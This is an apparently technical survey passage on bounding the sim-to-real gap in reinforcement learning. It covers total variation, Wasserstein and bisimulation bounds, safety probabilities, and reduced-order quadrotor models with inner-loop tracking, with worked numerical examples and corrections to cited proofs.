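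Their bound for an undiscounted run of H steps, with R = 1, is H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε. For 200 steps and ε = 0.01 it gives 113, compared with 199 from the older argument and a trivial bound of 200. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that can be much tighter when rewards are rare. If the total reward of a run never exceeds G, the gap is at most HGε. For a 200-step task with a single reward of 1 on success, an ε of 0.0001 gives 0.02. The first formula, which allows a reward of 1 at every step, gives about 2 for the same ε.

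### The probability of staying safe

Staying in the safe set for a whole run is like a reward of 1 paid once, at the end, to a vehicle that has never left. The coupling handles it directly. If the two runs are identical for all T steps, either both stay safe or neither does. The same holds for any other event that depends on the whole trajectory, so

|Pr_F(safe) − Pr_R(safe)| ≤ TV(trajectories) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

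If the one-step error varies between states, Tε can be replaced by the sum over steps of the average error at the states visited in the reduced model, because, as explained earlier, errors at other states do not affect when the coupled runs separate. Rabiei and colleagues apply a bound of this kind to quadrotors with an inner loop.

To guarantee safety, the probability of failure in the reduced model plus the possible increase on transfer must not exceed the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.025 and the policy leaves the safe set with probability 0.015 in the reduced model, the increase can be at most 0.01. The table gives the largest ε that keeps 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ within a given limit on the increase. The durations assume the quadrotor's time step of 0.05 seconds.

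| Steps T | Duration | ε for a budget of 0.1 | ε for a budget of 0.01 | ε for a budget of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 s | 0.0053 | 0.00050 | 0.000050 |
| 200 | 10 s | 0.00053 | 0.000050 | 0.0000050 |
| 1,000 | 50 s | 0.00011 | 0.000010 | 0.0000010 |
| 10,000 | 8 min 20 s | 0.000011 | 0.0000010 | 0.00000010 |

These requirements are severe. With gusts of 0.1 m/s, an ε of 0.00001 corresponds to a velocity error of 2.5 micrometres per second, about one four-thousandth of the error in gentle flight. Wasserstein bounds, which account for how far apart the runs are, can be less demanding, but they require smoothness assumptions.

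The robot that falls and never gets up attains this bound too, because it fails within T steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. But if the mismatch is a small shift hidden in noise, a different route gives a better result. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two trajectory distributions is the sum of the average one-step divergences, a fact that Wagenmaker and colleagues use in one of their proofs. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a shift of at most m at every step, the sum is at most Tm²/(2σ²), and Pinsker's inequality gives

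TV(trajectories) ≤ √T · m/(2σ).

The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, because small random disturbances partly mask a small systematic shift. For 1,000 steps, a budget of 0.01 and σ = 0.1 m/s, it allows a velocity error of 63 micrometres per second, 25 times as much as before. In gentle flight, with m = 0.01 m/s, it limits the change in safety probability over one second to 0.22, compared with 0.56 from 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. The square-root bound becomes vacuous after 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

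The divergence is poorly suited to rare, large errors. Suppose the full robot slips with probability 0.00001 per step and the reduced model never slips. The divergence from the full system to the reduced model is then infinite. The divergence in the other direction is finite, but over 1,000 steps Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.07, while the direct bound is 0.01.

The transfer error also depends on which safety quantity is transferred. Training with a constrained cost limits the expected number of unsafe steps in the reduced model. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.00001, this number can rise by about 5 on the full system, since a vehicle that leaves the safe set early may stay outside for the rest of the run. The probability of ever leaving can rise by only 0.01. The designer should therefore first use the expected cost to bound the failure probability in the reduced model, then add the transfer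 term. Transferring the expected cost first gives a bound of about 5 on the failure probability, which is vacuous.

### The cost of optimising on the wrong model

The results so far concern the transfer gap of a single policy. As explained earlier, the shortfall from training on the reduced model is at most twice that gap if the bound holds for both π_F and π_R, the best policies for the full system and the reduced model. The maximum one-step error covers every policy, so the sharper form gives

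J_F(π_F) − J_F(π_R) ≤ 2γεR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, this bound is 99.5, compared with the trivial bound of 100. Reinforcement learning rarely finds π_R exactly. Using a policy whose return in the reduced model is ξ below the best adds at most ξ to the bound. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Wagenmaker and colleagues give the simpler bound 2H²ε. The finite-horizon lemma in Lobel and Parr tightens this to H(H − 1)ε, which is about half as large.

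The reduced model's own value function also gives a bound on the shortfall. *Model approximation* splits the shortfall into two parts, the difference between the best returns on the two systems and the transfer gap of π_R. Each part is at most γε · span(V_R)/(1 − γ), where V_R is now the value function of π_R in the reduced model. If the span is 9.2, as for the robot that can get up, the shortfall is at most 18.2. The notes also derive a bound from the full system's optimal value function, but it is 1/(1 − γ) times as large, or 100 times in this example.

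The factor of two in the bound is nearly attainable. Suppose that a robot can walk, earning 1 per step, or shuffle, earning 0.51. On the full robot, walking is safe, but shuffling causes a fall in 1% of steps because the feet catch on the ground. In the reduced model, shuffling is safe and walking causes a fall in 1% of steps. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the reduced model predicts a return of 50.3 for walking and 51 for shuffling, so training produces a policy that shuffles. On the full robot, that policy returns 25.6, while walking would return 100. If the fall probability is instead ε = 0.001 and shuffling earns 0.92 per step, the shortfall is 16.3 and the bound is 18.0.

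So an error of 1% per step can ruin the policy that was best in the simulator, provided that the run is long and the damage permanent. Wagenmaker and colleagues have a small example that may seem to make the same point with a tiny error. In fact it concerns something else. In a run of H steps, the learner can at any time take a payment slightly below 1/2 + ε/2, which shrinks a little with each step of waiting, and the run then earns nothing more. If it waits until the end, it faces a gamble that pays 1. In the simulator, both final actions win with probability 1/2. In reality, one wins with probability 1/2 + ε and the other with probability 1/2 − ε, and nothing in the simulator indicates which is better. (The printed formula also pays the smaller reward at the final choice, but the optimal returns stated in the paper hold only if that payment is left out.)

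The simulator's best policy takes the payment at once and earns almost 1/2 + ε/2. The best possible result in reality is 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.01, the policy earns about 0.505 out of a possible 0.51, so the loss is small.

The remaining gap is hard to close by trial and error. The learner must discover which final action is better, but the simulator's policy never reaches the final choice. If the learner follows this policy but replaces some of its actions with random ones, it reaches the final choice only if it happens to wait at every step. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that if a share ζ of the actions is random, the learner needs at least (5/6)(2/ζ)^(H−1) runs on the real system. With fewer, its expected loss is at least ε/8 in one of the two possible versions of reality. For H = 20, this is about 440,000 runs if all actions are random, and more than 10²⁴ if a tenth of them are.

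To remedy this, they train policies in the simulator to reach as many different situations as possible, then use those policies to collect real data. In the example, the simulator is exact until the final gamble, so a policy that always waits works equally well in reality and soon reveals the better action. But the general theorem requires a very accurate simulator, with ε ≤ 1/(8192H) for this example, or about 0.000006 when H = 20.

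They also tested the idea on a real Franka robot arm that had to push a puck to the edge of a table. Policies trained to solve the task in simulation failed on the real arm. Further training on the arm failed in all six attempts when it used only data collected by the policy being trained, but succeeded in all six when it also used data from the exploratory policies. Nobody measured ε for the arm, so the experiment supports the method but does not test the theorem's condition.

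## Smoothness assumptions and what happens without them

Unlike total variation, Wasserstein-1 distance is small when a deterministic simulator is nearly right. However, it bounds the error in the predicted return only if small differences between states lead to small differences in later rewards.

### The Wasserstein bound on the return

The proof of the simulation lemma splits the transfer gap at a state into the error of the current step, γ(E_F[V_R(s′)] − E_R[V_R(s′)]), and the gap one step later. Suppose that the two kernels under the policy are never more than w apart in Wasserstein-1 distance, and that the value function V_R has Lipschitz constant L_V. Each step then contributes an error of at most γ·L_V·w, and the discounted sum over all steps gives

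|J_F(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ γ · L_V · w/(1 − γ).

Like the span, L_V can be taken from the value function of either system. For a reduced-order model, the practical choice is the reduced model's value function, because the designer has that model's equations and the full system's value function also depends on the omitted variables.

To bound L_V, start two copies of the same system a distance d apart and run the same policy on both. If κ is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel under the policy, some coupling keeps the average distance between the copies after t steps at or below κᵗd. If the reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, the rewards at step t differ by at most L_r·κᵗd on average. Summing with discounting gives

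L_V ≤ L_r/(1 − γκ), provided that γκ < 1.

This example uses L_r = 1 per metre, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.001 m. With κ = 0.9, L_V is at most 9.2 and the gap is at most 0.9. With κ = 1, L_V is at most 100 and the gap is at most 9.9. With κ = 1.01, the bound on the gap is 990. With κ = 1.02, the sum diverges, so the argument gives no bound.

The real gap does not become infinite at κ = 1.02. Let D(t) be the average distance between the reduced model and the full system at step t, under the best coupling. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most κ and adds at most w, so

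D(t) ≤ w(1 + κ + κ² + … + κᵗ⁻¹).

Rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, however far apart the states are. Capping each step's difference at 1 limits the gap for κ = 1.02 to about 35 out of a possible 100.

For a finite horizon of H steps without discounting, the same recursion gives a gap of at most L_r times the sum of D(t) from t = 0 to H − 1. The table uses L_r = 1 per metre and w = 0.001 m.

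| κ | Distance after 200 steps | Gap, H = 20 | Gap, H = 200 | Gap, H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 m | 0.11 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.19 | 19.9 | 500 |
| 1.02 | 2.6 m | 0.21 | 119 | about 10⁹ |

The gap grows linearly with H when κ is below 1, quadratically when κ = 1, and exponentially when κ is above 1. κ hardly matters over 20 steps, which is one second for the quadrotor, but over 1,000 steps it determines whether there is a usable bound.

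### How the policy changes κ

Let L_s be the Lipschitz constant of the kernel with respect to the state when the action is fixed, L_a its constant with respect to the action, and L_π that of the policy. The triangle inequality gives

κ ≤ L_s + L_a · L_π.

This formula gives a valid upper bound on κ, but the bound is often too loose to be useful because it ignores the direction of the policy's action. Suppose a vehicle's velocity obeys v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.05a and the policy brakes with a = −2v. Then L_s = 1, L_a = 0.05 and L_π = 2, so the formula gives a bound of 1.1. The combined system is v(t+1) = 0.9v(t), so the true κ is 0.9. Feedback control works by making the two terms offset each other, so κ has to be computed from the combined system.

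It also depends on how one measures distance between states. Take the quadrotor's horizontal motion in the reduced model, with p the displacement from the goal, and let the policy command an acceleration of −2p − 2.9v. Every deviation is then a sum of two parts, one shrinking by 5% per step and the other by 10%. But if the designer counts 1 m/s as 1 m and uses ordinary Euclidean distance, κ comes out at 1.003, because a vehicle with the wrong velocity first drifts away in position before it returns. The distance

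|1.9Δp + 0.855Δv| + |0.9Δp + 0.855Δv|,

where Δp and Δv are the differences in position and velocity, separates the two parts and gives κ = 0.95.

The choice of distance has a large effect on the bound. Suppose the velocity error is at most 0.01 m/s per step, as in gentle flight, and γ = 0.995. The part of the reward that depends on the squared distance to the goal has a slope of at most 0.25 per metre, and on the 10-metre square it can change the return by at most 324. Euclidean distance bounds the gap in this part by 304, which is nearly vacuous, while the adapted distance bounds it by 17 for the same vehicle, policy and error.

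A kernel with κ below 1 is a contraction, since any two copies of the system approach each other on average. Control theorists call this kind of convergence between trajectories incremental stability. It is stronger than ordinary stability, which only concerns convergence to a chosen target. Its exponential form is usually defined more flexibly than κ < 1, allowing the distance after t steps to be as large as C·λᵗ times the initial distance, where λ is below 1 and the constant C may exceed 1. The value function then has Lipschitz constant at most C·L_r/(1 − γλ), so a temporary increase in distance makes the bound larger by a factor of C but still finite.

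Some sensible policies are not incrementally stable. A policy that steers left or right around an obstacle can drive apart two vehicles that start in neighbouring states, although both reach the goal. Two copies of a walking robot can settle into the same gait half a step out of phase and stay that way, which makes κ at least 1. This problem does not arise if an external clock sets the rhythm of both copies.

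### Bounds that do not need a smooth policy

A model's optimal value function can be proved Lipschitz without assuming that the optimal policy is smooth. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, by Zhou, Song and Yüksel, instead assumes that taking the same action in any two states a distance d apart gives next-state distributions at most κ₀d apart in Wasserstein-1 distance. When γκ₀ < 1, the optimal value function has Lipschitz constant at most L_r/(1 − γκ₀).

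We can see why by computing the optimal value function in rounds, starting from zero. For each action, a round adds the immediate reward to γ times the average of the current function over the next state. If the current function has Lipschitz constant L, each result has a constant of at most L_r + γκ₀L. Choosing the best action at every state cannot raise this bound, because the maximum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them. The bounds converge to L_r/(1 − γκ₀), which does not depend on the policy.

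The paper's main theorem for discounted costs bounds the shortfall. Written for rewards that both systems share, its most convenient version is

J_F(π_F) − J_F(π_R) ≤ 2γ · L_V · w/(1 − γ),

where L_V now belongs to the optimal value function of the reduced model, and w is the largest distance over all states and actions. With L_r = 1, γ = 0.99, κ₀ = 0.9 and w = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.8. If only the full system is known to be smooth, the theorem loses another factor of 1/(1 − γ) and allows 182. So it pays to have the smoothness in the reduced model, where the designer can check it. The paper points out that this version covers a smooth approximation of a system that is not itself Lipschitz. Its basic assumptions still require bounded continuous costs, a compact set of actions, and kernels under which the average of every bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously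 with state and action.

*Model approximation* includes an application to simulators without noise. If the real system adds random disturbances with mean zero and the model leaves them out, w is the average size of a disturbance. Gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s give w = 0.08 m/s, whereas the total variation distance would be 1.

For systems that run indefinitely, Zhou, Song and Yüksel also bound the loss in average cost per step. They multiply the discounted bound by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1. This works only if the discounted bound grows no faster than 1/(1 − γ). The result requires a compact state space and κ₀ below 1 in both systems. If both have κ₀ = 0.9 and L_r = 1, the loss is at most 20w per step, or 0.02 for w = 0.001.

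Their other average-cost result replaces compactness with a minorisation condition. Whatever the current state and action, the next state must follow one common distribution with probability at least α. The first version of the bound contains a factor of 2/α. A second version drops this factor but also needs the approximate model's relative value function, which compares starting states when future rewards are not discounted. Machines are very unlikely to satisfy the condition with a useful α. With gusts of 0.1 m/s, the next-velocity distributions of two vehicles whose speeds differ by 2 m/s overlap by an area of about 10⁻²³, and α cannot be larger than that.

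The condition κ₀ < 1 fails for any robot that can stand still in two places under the same action. For example, two quadrotors hovering in different places under the same command both stay where they are. No choice of distance can make them approach each other, so κ₀ is at least 1 and the average-cost theorem does not apply. With discounting at γ = 0.995, the theorem holds for κ₀ up to about 1.005. The quadrotor meets this condition if a velocity difference of 1 m/s counts as much as a position difference of 10 m, but the bound on the shortfall in the distance part of the reward is then about 4,000, while the largest possible shortfall is 324.

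Redefining the action avoids this problem. The policy now chooses an offset u from a fixed range, and the vehicle accelerates at −2p − 2.9v + u. Two vehicles with the same fixed u then approach each other, with κ₀ = 0.95 in the adapted distance. The shortfall bound falls to 34, measured against the best policy that also uses these offsets.

### Contact and impact

Everything so far assumes that the next state varies continuously with the current one, and a foot striking the ground violates this. Consider two copies of a robot, each with a foot that descends at 2 m/s and stops on contact. If one foot starts a micrometre higher, it can land just after the end of a time step while the other lands just before. Their speeds at the end of the step then differ by 2 m/s, and this difference stays the same however small the gap in height, so no finite κ is large enough.

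This difference vanishes at the next step, when both feet are down. The remedy is to compare the systems once per footstep, just after both have landed, instead of at every time step. κ then describes the map from one footstep to the next, and w is the error accumulated over one footstep. The comparison makes sense only if both systems make and break contacts in the same order.

A foot landing near the edge of a kerb is worse, because the two outcomes stay different. Physical noise makes κ finite, but a robot that places its feet precisely still has a κ far above 1. If the landing point varies with standard deviation σ (in metres) and the kerb is 10 cm high, shifting the aim by a small distance changes the average outcome by at most 0.1/(σ√(2π)) times that distance. For σ = 1 cm the edge can add 4 to κ, and the addition falls below 1 only when σ exceeds 4 cm.

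A reduced model with massless legs can be smooth even if the robot's dynamics are not, so the bound that uses the reduced model's L_V still holds. But the robot's discontinuity contributes to the model error w. If the full system's next state jumps by 2 m/s between neighbouring states, a continuous model must be wrong by at least 1 m/s on one side of the jump, so w is at least 1 m/s if it is defined as the maximum error over all states.

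Averaging the error over the states that the full system visits is less strict, but it requires evidence about how often that system comes near such a jump. Without that evidence, the fallback is total variation, which does not require smoothness.

### Actuator saturation

A limit on thrust or torque preserves Lipschitz continuity, because clipping two commands never increases the difference between them, but it breaks the contraction. The policy above commands 18 m/s² when the quadrotor is 9 m from the goal, but a pitch limit of 22.5 degrees allows only about 3.8 m/s² at hover thrust. Two quadrotors flying at the same limit receive the same acceleration even if their states differ, so their velocity difference persists and their position difference can grow. The bound of 17 therefore holds only while the policy's commands stay within the limits.

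One can replace the single κ with a separate factor for each phase of the flight. The adapted distance between two quadrotors can grow by a factor of 7.2 during one second of saturated flight, and about two seconds of unsaturated flight undo this growth. A policy therefore still contracts over the whole cycle if it saturates briefly and recovers for longer, but not if it spends most of its time saturated.

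If the reduced model leaves out the limit, as the rigid-body model in *GLiDE* leaves out torque limits, its κ stays the same but the one-step error grows. Commanding an acceleration of 18 m/s² and getting 3.8 m/s² produces a velocity error of 0.7 m/s in a single step, 70 times the error in gentle flight. Adding the limit to the reduced model removes most of that error and takes almost no extra computing time.

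### Rewards that jump and policies that are steep

The quadrotor's bonus of 10 stops abruptly at the edge of a 0.1 m circle around the goal, which makes L_r infinite. A designer can substitute a cone that falls from 10 at the goal to 0 at 0.1 m. The cone never exceeds the true bonus, so any lower bound on the full system's return with the cone also holds with the true bonus. But the cone's slope is 100 per metre. With κ = 0.95 and the same one-step error as before, the bound on the gap is about 6,700, which is vacuous because the bonus can add at most 2,000 to the return.

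The failure occurs because, with these values, the bound allows the two vehicles to settle up to 0.37 m apart, more than three times the radius of the circle. A bonus that fades out over 5 m has a slope of 2 per metre and a gap of at most 134, which is usable but applies to a different, more lenient task. The alternative is to rely on noise that is physically present, which turns w into a total variation distance and makes the slope irrelevant. The guarantees for cascaded systems in the next section assume Lipschitz continuity in total variation for this purpose.

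Neural network policies are usually Lipschitz, but their provable constants tend to be large. If the activation functions never have a slope above 1, the network's constant is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices. For three layers whose matrices each have norm 5, that product is 125. With a time step of 0.05 s, this adds 6.25 to the estimate of κ, so γκ is far above 1 and the bound no longer applies. The network's true slope may be much smaller and may act in a stabilising direction. Computing the slope of the combined system over small regions of the state space gives tighter estimates than multiplying norms, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of state variables.

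Another option uses the smoothness of the optimal value function. Suppose that from every state the network's return in the reduced model is at most ξ below the best possible. Its value function may have cliffs, but none can add more than ξ to the difference between two averages. The transfer gap is then at most

γ(L_V · w + ξ)/(1 − γ),

with L_V taken from the optimal value function. For γ = 0.99, a ξ of 0.1 adds 9.9 to the gap. The condition must hold from *every* state, and reinforcement learning tends to produce good behaviour only in states that the policy visited during training.

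### Bisimulation metrics

In the quadrotor example, a better choice of distance turned a bound of 304 into one of 17. Bisimulation metrics take this idea to its end and derive the distance from the decision problem. Two states are close if they pay similar rewards and lead to next states that are themselves close. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define such a distance between a state s of one system and a state s′ of another:

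d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { |r₁(s, a) − r₂(s′, a)| + γW₁(P₁(·|s, a), P₂(·|s′, a); d) }.

The Wasserstein distance on the right uses d to measure how far probability moves, so d appears on both sides of the equation. One can find d by starting with d = 0 everywhere, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly substituting the result back in. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward difference. For γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to at most 1% of the largest possible distance.

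The optimal values satisfy |V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′), so the value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in this distance by construction, without any condition on κ. A discontinuity in the reward or the dynamics makes some distances large, but never infinite. Two feet that land a moment apart are close in this distance if their later rewards agree, even though their speeds briefly differ by 2 m/s.

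The metric equals the true gap in the earlier example of a robot that falls only in the full system, with probability 0.01 per step, and stays down. For γ = 0.99, a standing robot in one system and a fallen one in the other are 100 apart. The distance x between the two standing robots satisfies x = 0.99(0.99x + 0.01 · 100), which gives 49.7. If fallen robots get up with probability 0.1 per step in both systems, the same calculation gives 8.3, which is again the true gap, whereas the span bound gave 9.1.

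The metric can compare systems with different state variables, which matters for reduced-order models. It compares a reduced state with a full state that includes pitch and pitch rate, without requiring weights for the omitted variables. It also detects the steady wind that averaging hid in the earlier example, because it compares the reduced vehicle with the full vehicle separately for wind from the left and wind from the right, and both distances are positive.

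For transfer, Tao, Xu and You let the policy act on the full system through a map f from full states to reduced states, such as one that drops the pitch variables. They prove that the return lost on the full system, compared with the best policy there, is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · max d(f(s′), s′) + ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) · ξ,

where ξ is again the largest shortfall of the policy in the reduced model. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, give the same bound for a network and its simulator with a shared state space. They stress that the two terms simply add, so engineers can improve the simulator and the policy separately.

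The factor of 2/(1 − γ) cancels most of the metric's advantage. For the robot that falls and stays down, the bound is 200 × 49.7, or almost 10,000, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound drops below 100 only when the chance of falling is under about 0.00005 per step. The factor arises because d compares the two systems only under the same action, but after one step they may be in different states, where the policy chooses different actions. The term with ξ is also large, at 199ξ for γ = 0.99. When both systems share a state space and the reduced model is smooth, the argument used above for neural networks gives 100ξ, because a policy's value cannot exceed the optimal value.

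A version of the distance for one fixed policy avoids the extra factor. It replaces the maximum over actions with the policy's own average reward and transitions, and Tao and colleagues show that it bounds the difference in that policy's value. This result is more useful for certifying a policy that has finished training. Their bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1, which they name as the main limitation. This problem does not arise over a fixed number of steps, because one can run the recursion exactly that many times with γ = 1 and the same induction proof applies.

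*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the metric to systems with different actions. The extended metric matches each action in one system with the closest action in the other, and the distance between two states is that of the worst-matched action. This suits legged robots whose reduced model takes a body acceleration as its action and whose full system takes motor torques. The transfer bound then has an extra term for the map that converts one kind of action into the other.

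The bound held in every trial on randomly generated decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions, with 100 trials for each of γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. An earlier similarity measure sometimes fell below the true loss. Twice the largest distance, without the factor of 1/(1 − γ), also exceeded the loss in every trial, but the paper gives no proof that it always does. For the falling robot, this would give 99.5 instead of almost 10,000, and 99.5 happens to equal the shortfall bound that the coupling argument proves in total variation.

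The metric is hard to compute for a robot because the theory covers finite state spaces and requires a distance for every pair of states, each from its own optimisation problem. Dividing each quadrotor variable into only 10 intervals produces 10,000 reduced states and a million full states, hence 10 billion pairs in every round. The wireless-network paper proposes replacing the Wasserstein distance with total variation, which removes the repeated optimisation, but the transfer bound then contains 2/(1 − γ)² and comes to 19,800 for the falling robot. The bound also takes its maximum over every pitch angle and pitch rate, including combinations that a good inner loop would never produce.

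## Reduced models with a tracking controller

A worst case over every pitch angle does not account for the inner loop, which keeps the pitch close to the angle the policy commands. Rabiei and colleagues used this fact in a 2024 paper to bound the loss of return, and in a 2026 paper they extended the theory to the probability of staying safe. Both papers bound the one-step error by the tracking error, the distance between the omitted state and its reference.

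### The cascade assumptions

The theory divides the full state into an outer state S, which the reduced model keeps, and an inner state X, which it omits. For the quadrotor, S holds the positions and velocities, and X holds the pitch (and, in the 2026 version, the pitch rate). The policy takes only S as input, and at each step it outputs an outer action A, such as the thrust, and a reference X* for the inner state. The safety theorem requires six assumptions.

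1. The next inner state depends on the current inner state and the inner loop's input, but not on the outer state or the outer action.
2. If the inner state is exactly x, the full system moves the outer state as the reduced model does under the command x.
3. Both systems start from the same distribution of outer states.
4. The mean tracking error e(t) = E‖X(t) − X*(t)‖ satisfies e(t) ≤ α·e(t−1) + β·E‖X*(t) − X*(t−1)‖, with α below 1.
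5. The expected changes of the reference add up to at most D over the run.
6. Changing the command in the reduced model by some amount moves the distribution of the next outer state by at most L times that amount, in total variation.

The first assumption would fail for a quadrotor whose pitch reacts to its airspeed. The second assumption makes bad tracking the only source of error, so the theorem does not apply if the full vehicle has drag and the reduced model does not, however good the inner loop is.

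The fourth is a form of input-to-state stability: the error dies out while the reference stands still, and otherwise remains in proportion to how much the reference moves. It is easy to verify for the simpler quadrotor of 2024. Its pitch equation, given earlier, implies

θ(t+1) − θ*(t+1) = e^(−KΔt) · (θ(t) − θ*(t)) + (θ*(t) − θ*(t+1)),

so α = e^(−KΔt) and β = 1.

The 2024 paper has a weaker version of the fifth assumption, in which the reference changes by at most C per step on average. Some finite D exists whenever the references have a bounded range and the run is finite, so the assumption by itself excludes almost nothing, and the theorem's usefulness depends on the size of D.

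### From tracking error to failure probability

The first step is to apply the tracking inequality repeatedly, back to the start of the run. If d(k) is the expected change of the reference at step k and e₀ is the initial error, then

e(t) ≤ αᵗ·e₀ + β Σ αᵗ⁻ᵏ·d(k), summed over k = 1, …, t.

When the pitch is X and the command is X*, the full vehicle's next outer state has, by the second assumption, the distribution that the reduced model gives for the command X, while the reduced model uses X*. By the sixth assumption, these two distributions differ by at most L‖X − X*‖. Averaging over X gives a one-step error of at most L·e(t) in total variation.

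The distance between whole trajectories is at most the sum of the one-step errors. In that sum the initial error appears with the weights 1, α, α², …, which add up to at most 1/(1 − α), and so does every later change of the reference. Therefore

TV(trajectories) ≤ L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The policy's training constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps in the reduced model to δ, so its probability of ever leaving the safe set there is at most δ too. On the full system,

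Pr(leaving the safe set) ≤ δ + L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The horizon T does not appear in this formula only because D already accounts for it. If the reference keeps moving by C per step, D is CT, and the bound grows without limit as T increases. The difference in total cost between two systems can actually grow this way. Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control*, compare a system that stays at zero with one that drifts by 1/n per step. For every n, the drifting system eventually incurs the full cost of 1 per step, while the other incurs none.

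Rabiei and colleagues suggest training with a correspondingly smaller δ to compensate for the transfer term. This works only if the transfer term is below the failure probability allowed on the full system.

### The bound on the return

The 2024 preprint contains slips in its geometric sums, so it is safer to derive the return bound afresh. Suppose that every reward lies between −B and B and depends on the outer state, the action and the *commanded* pitch. (A reward that depended on the true pitch would add a term of its own.) Up to step t, the two trajectories differ in total variation by at most L(e(0) + … + e(t−1)), so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 2B times that. An error at step u affects every later reward, and the discount weights of those rewards add up to γᵘ⁺¹/(1 − γ). Hence

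|J_F(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ (2BLγ/(1 − γ)) · E, where E = Σ γᵘ·e(u).

Multiplying the tracking inequality by γᵘ and summing over u gives E ≤ e₀ + γαE + γβC/(1 − γ). Solving for E yields

|J_F(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ (2BLγ/((1 − γ)(1 − γα))) · (e₀ + γβC/(1 − γ)).

Rabiei and colleagues' printed result has the same term in C once the two definitions of L are reconciled and a single norm is used throughout. In the preprint's own notation, the final formula lacks a factor ρ that converts between norms. The term in e₀ is too small because the preprint gives the sum of γᵗ from t = 1 as γ²/(1 − γ) instead of γ/(1 − γ). This changes the term by less than 0.5% at the paper's γ of 0.995, but at γ = 0.5 the printed term can be half the correct one. Another sum is misprinted but is correct in the next line of the proof. These errors don't affect the paper's qualitative conclusion that better tracking gives a smaller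 bound.

How small does the bound get? Two returns can never differ by more than 2B/(1 − γ), so the bound says something only if

γL(e₀ + γβC/(1 − γ))/(1 − γα) < 1.

The reward limit B no longer appears. With γ = 0.995, a fast inner loop with α = 0.05 and β = 1, no initial error, and L = 3.9 per radian (justified below), the reference may change by at most 0.0012 radians (0.07 degrees) per step on average, while the policy's references range over 45 degrees. If the designer knows the span of the reduced model's value function, that span can replace 2B/(1 − γ) in the bound, as in the simulation lemma, which may tighten the bound considerably.

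### What the proofs assume about the pitch

The fixed weights that both proofs use to average over the pitch, discussed earlier, depend on neither the outer state nor the current reference. The 2024 paper states that one of its steps needs the inner state to be independent of its reference, but the purpose of an inner loop is to make the two agree. The proofs also write the probability of an outer trajectory as a product of one-step kernels, as if the outer state alone were Markov. It isn't, because past positions and commands carry information about the present pitch.

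A small example shows that the problem goes beyond wording and can make the 2026 paper's proposition false. Suppose half the vehicles start left of the goal with a pitch of 0.2 radians, half start right of it with a pitch of −0.2, and the policy commands exactly these angles for a while. Tracking is perfect and the references do not move, so e₀ and D are both zero and the proposition gives a one-step error of zero. But the paper defines this error with an averaged kernel, which for a vehicle on the left gives a weight of one half to the pitch of the vehicles on the right. With gusts of 0.05 m/s in each velocity component, the resulting total variation distance from the reduced model is 0.47. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, because every vehicle does exactly what the reduced model predicts.

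The repair is to condition on the history. Let H(t) contain all outer states, actions and references up to step t. Given H(t) *and* the pitch X(t), the next outer state follows the reduced model's kernel with X(t) as the command. That is just the second assumption together with the Markov property of the complete state. Given H(t) alone, the next outer state therefore follows an average of such kernels, weighted by whatever the history implies about the pitch. Its distance from the reduced model's prediction is at most

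L · E[ ‖X(t) − X*(t)‖ given H(t) ].

Averaging this over the histories of the full system gives L·e(t), where e(t) is the tracking error of the real closed loop. The averaging requires no independence assumption.

Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty (2017) prove in *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* that the distance between two joint distributions is at most the sum of the distances between their conditional distributions, each averaged over histories drawn from only one of the two. This inequality allows the per-step distances to be added. They state it for finite sets and define the distances on the two sides with different factors of ½, but the proof uses plain L1 distances, so halving both sides gives the total variation version. The same proof works with densities. The policy adds nothing to the sum because it responds to a given outer state in the same way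 on both systems. The total is L times the sum of the tracking errors, so the argument appears to recover the 2026 bound, including its constants.

It also needs fewer assumptions than the original, since it does not use the first cascade assumption directly. That assumption is still useful in practice, because if the inner loop does not depend on the outer state, an engineer can establish α and β by testing that loop separately. The same conditioning repairs the return bound.

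### The two quadrotor experiments

Both experiments train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. In the 2024 experiment, the policy trained for a million episodes in the reduced model. The reward was a bonus of 1 within 5 centimetres of the target in each direction, minus a penalty proportional to the distance from the target. Rabiei and colleagues then ran the policy on the full simulator with different pitch gains, averaging the return over 100 random starts for each gain. As the gain increased, the return in the full simulator came closer to the return in the reduced model. In plots for gains of 1, 2 and 60 per second, the vehicle approaches the target faster at the higher gains.

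The commanded pitch also varied more at low gains, because the policy keeps correcting when the vehicle is not where it should be. A designer therefore cannot set α and the reference change C independently, since a slow inner loop makes both worse.

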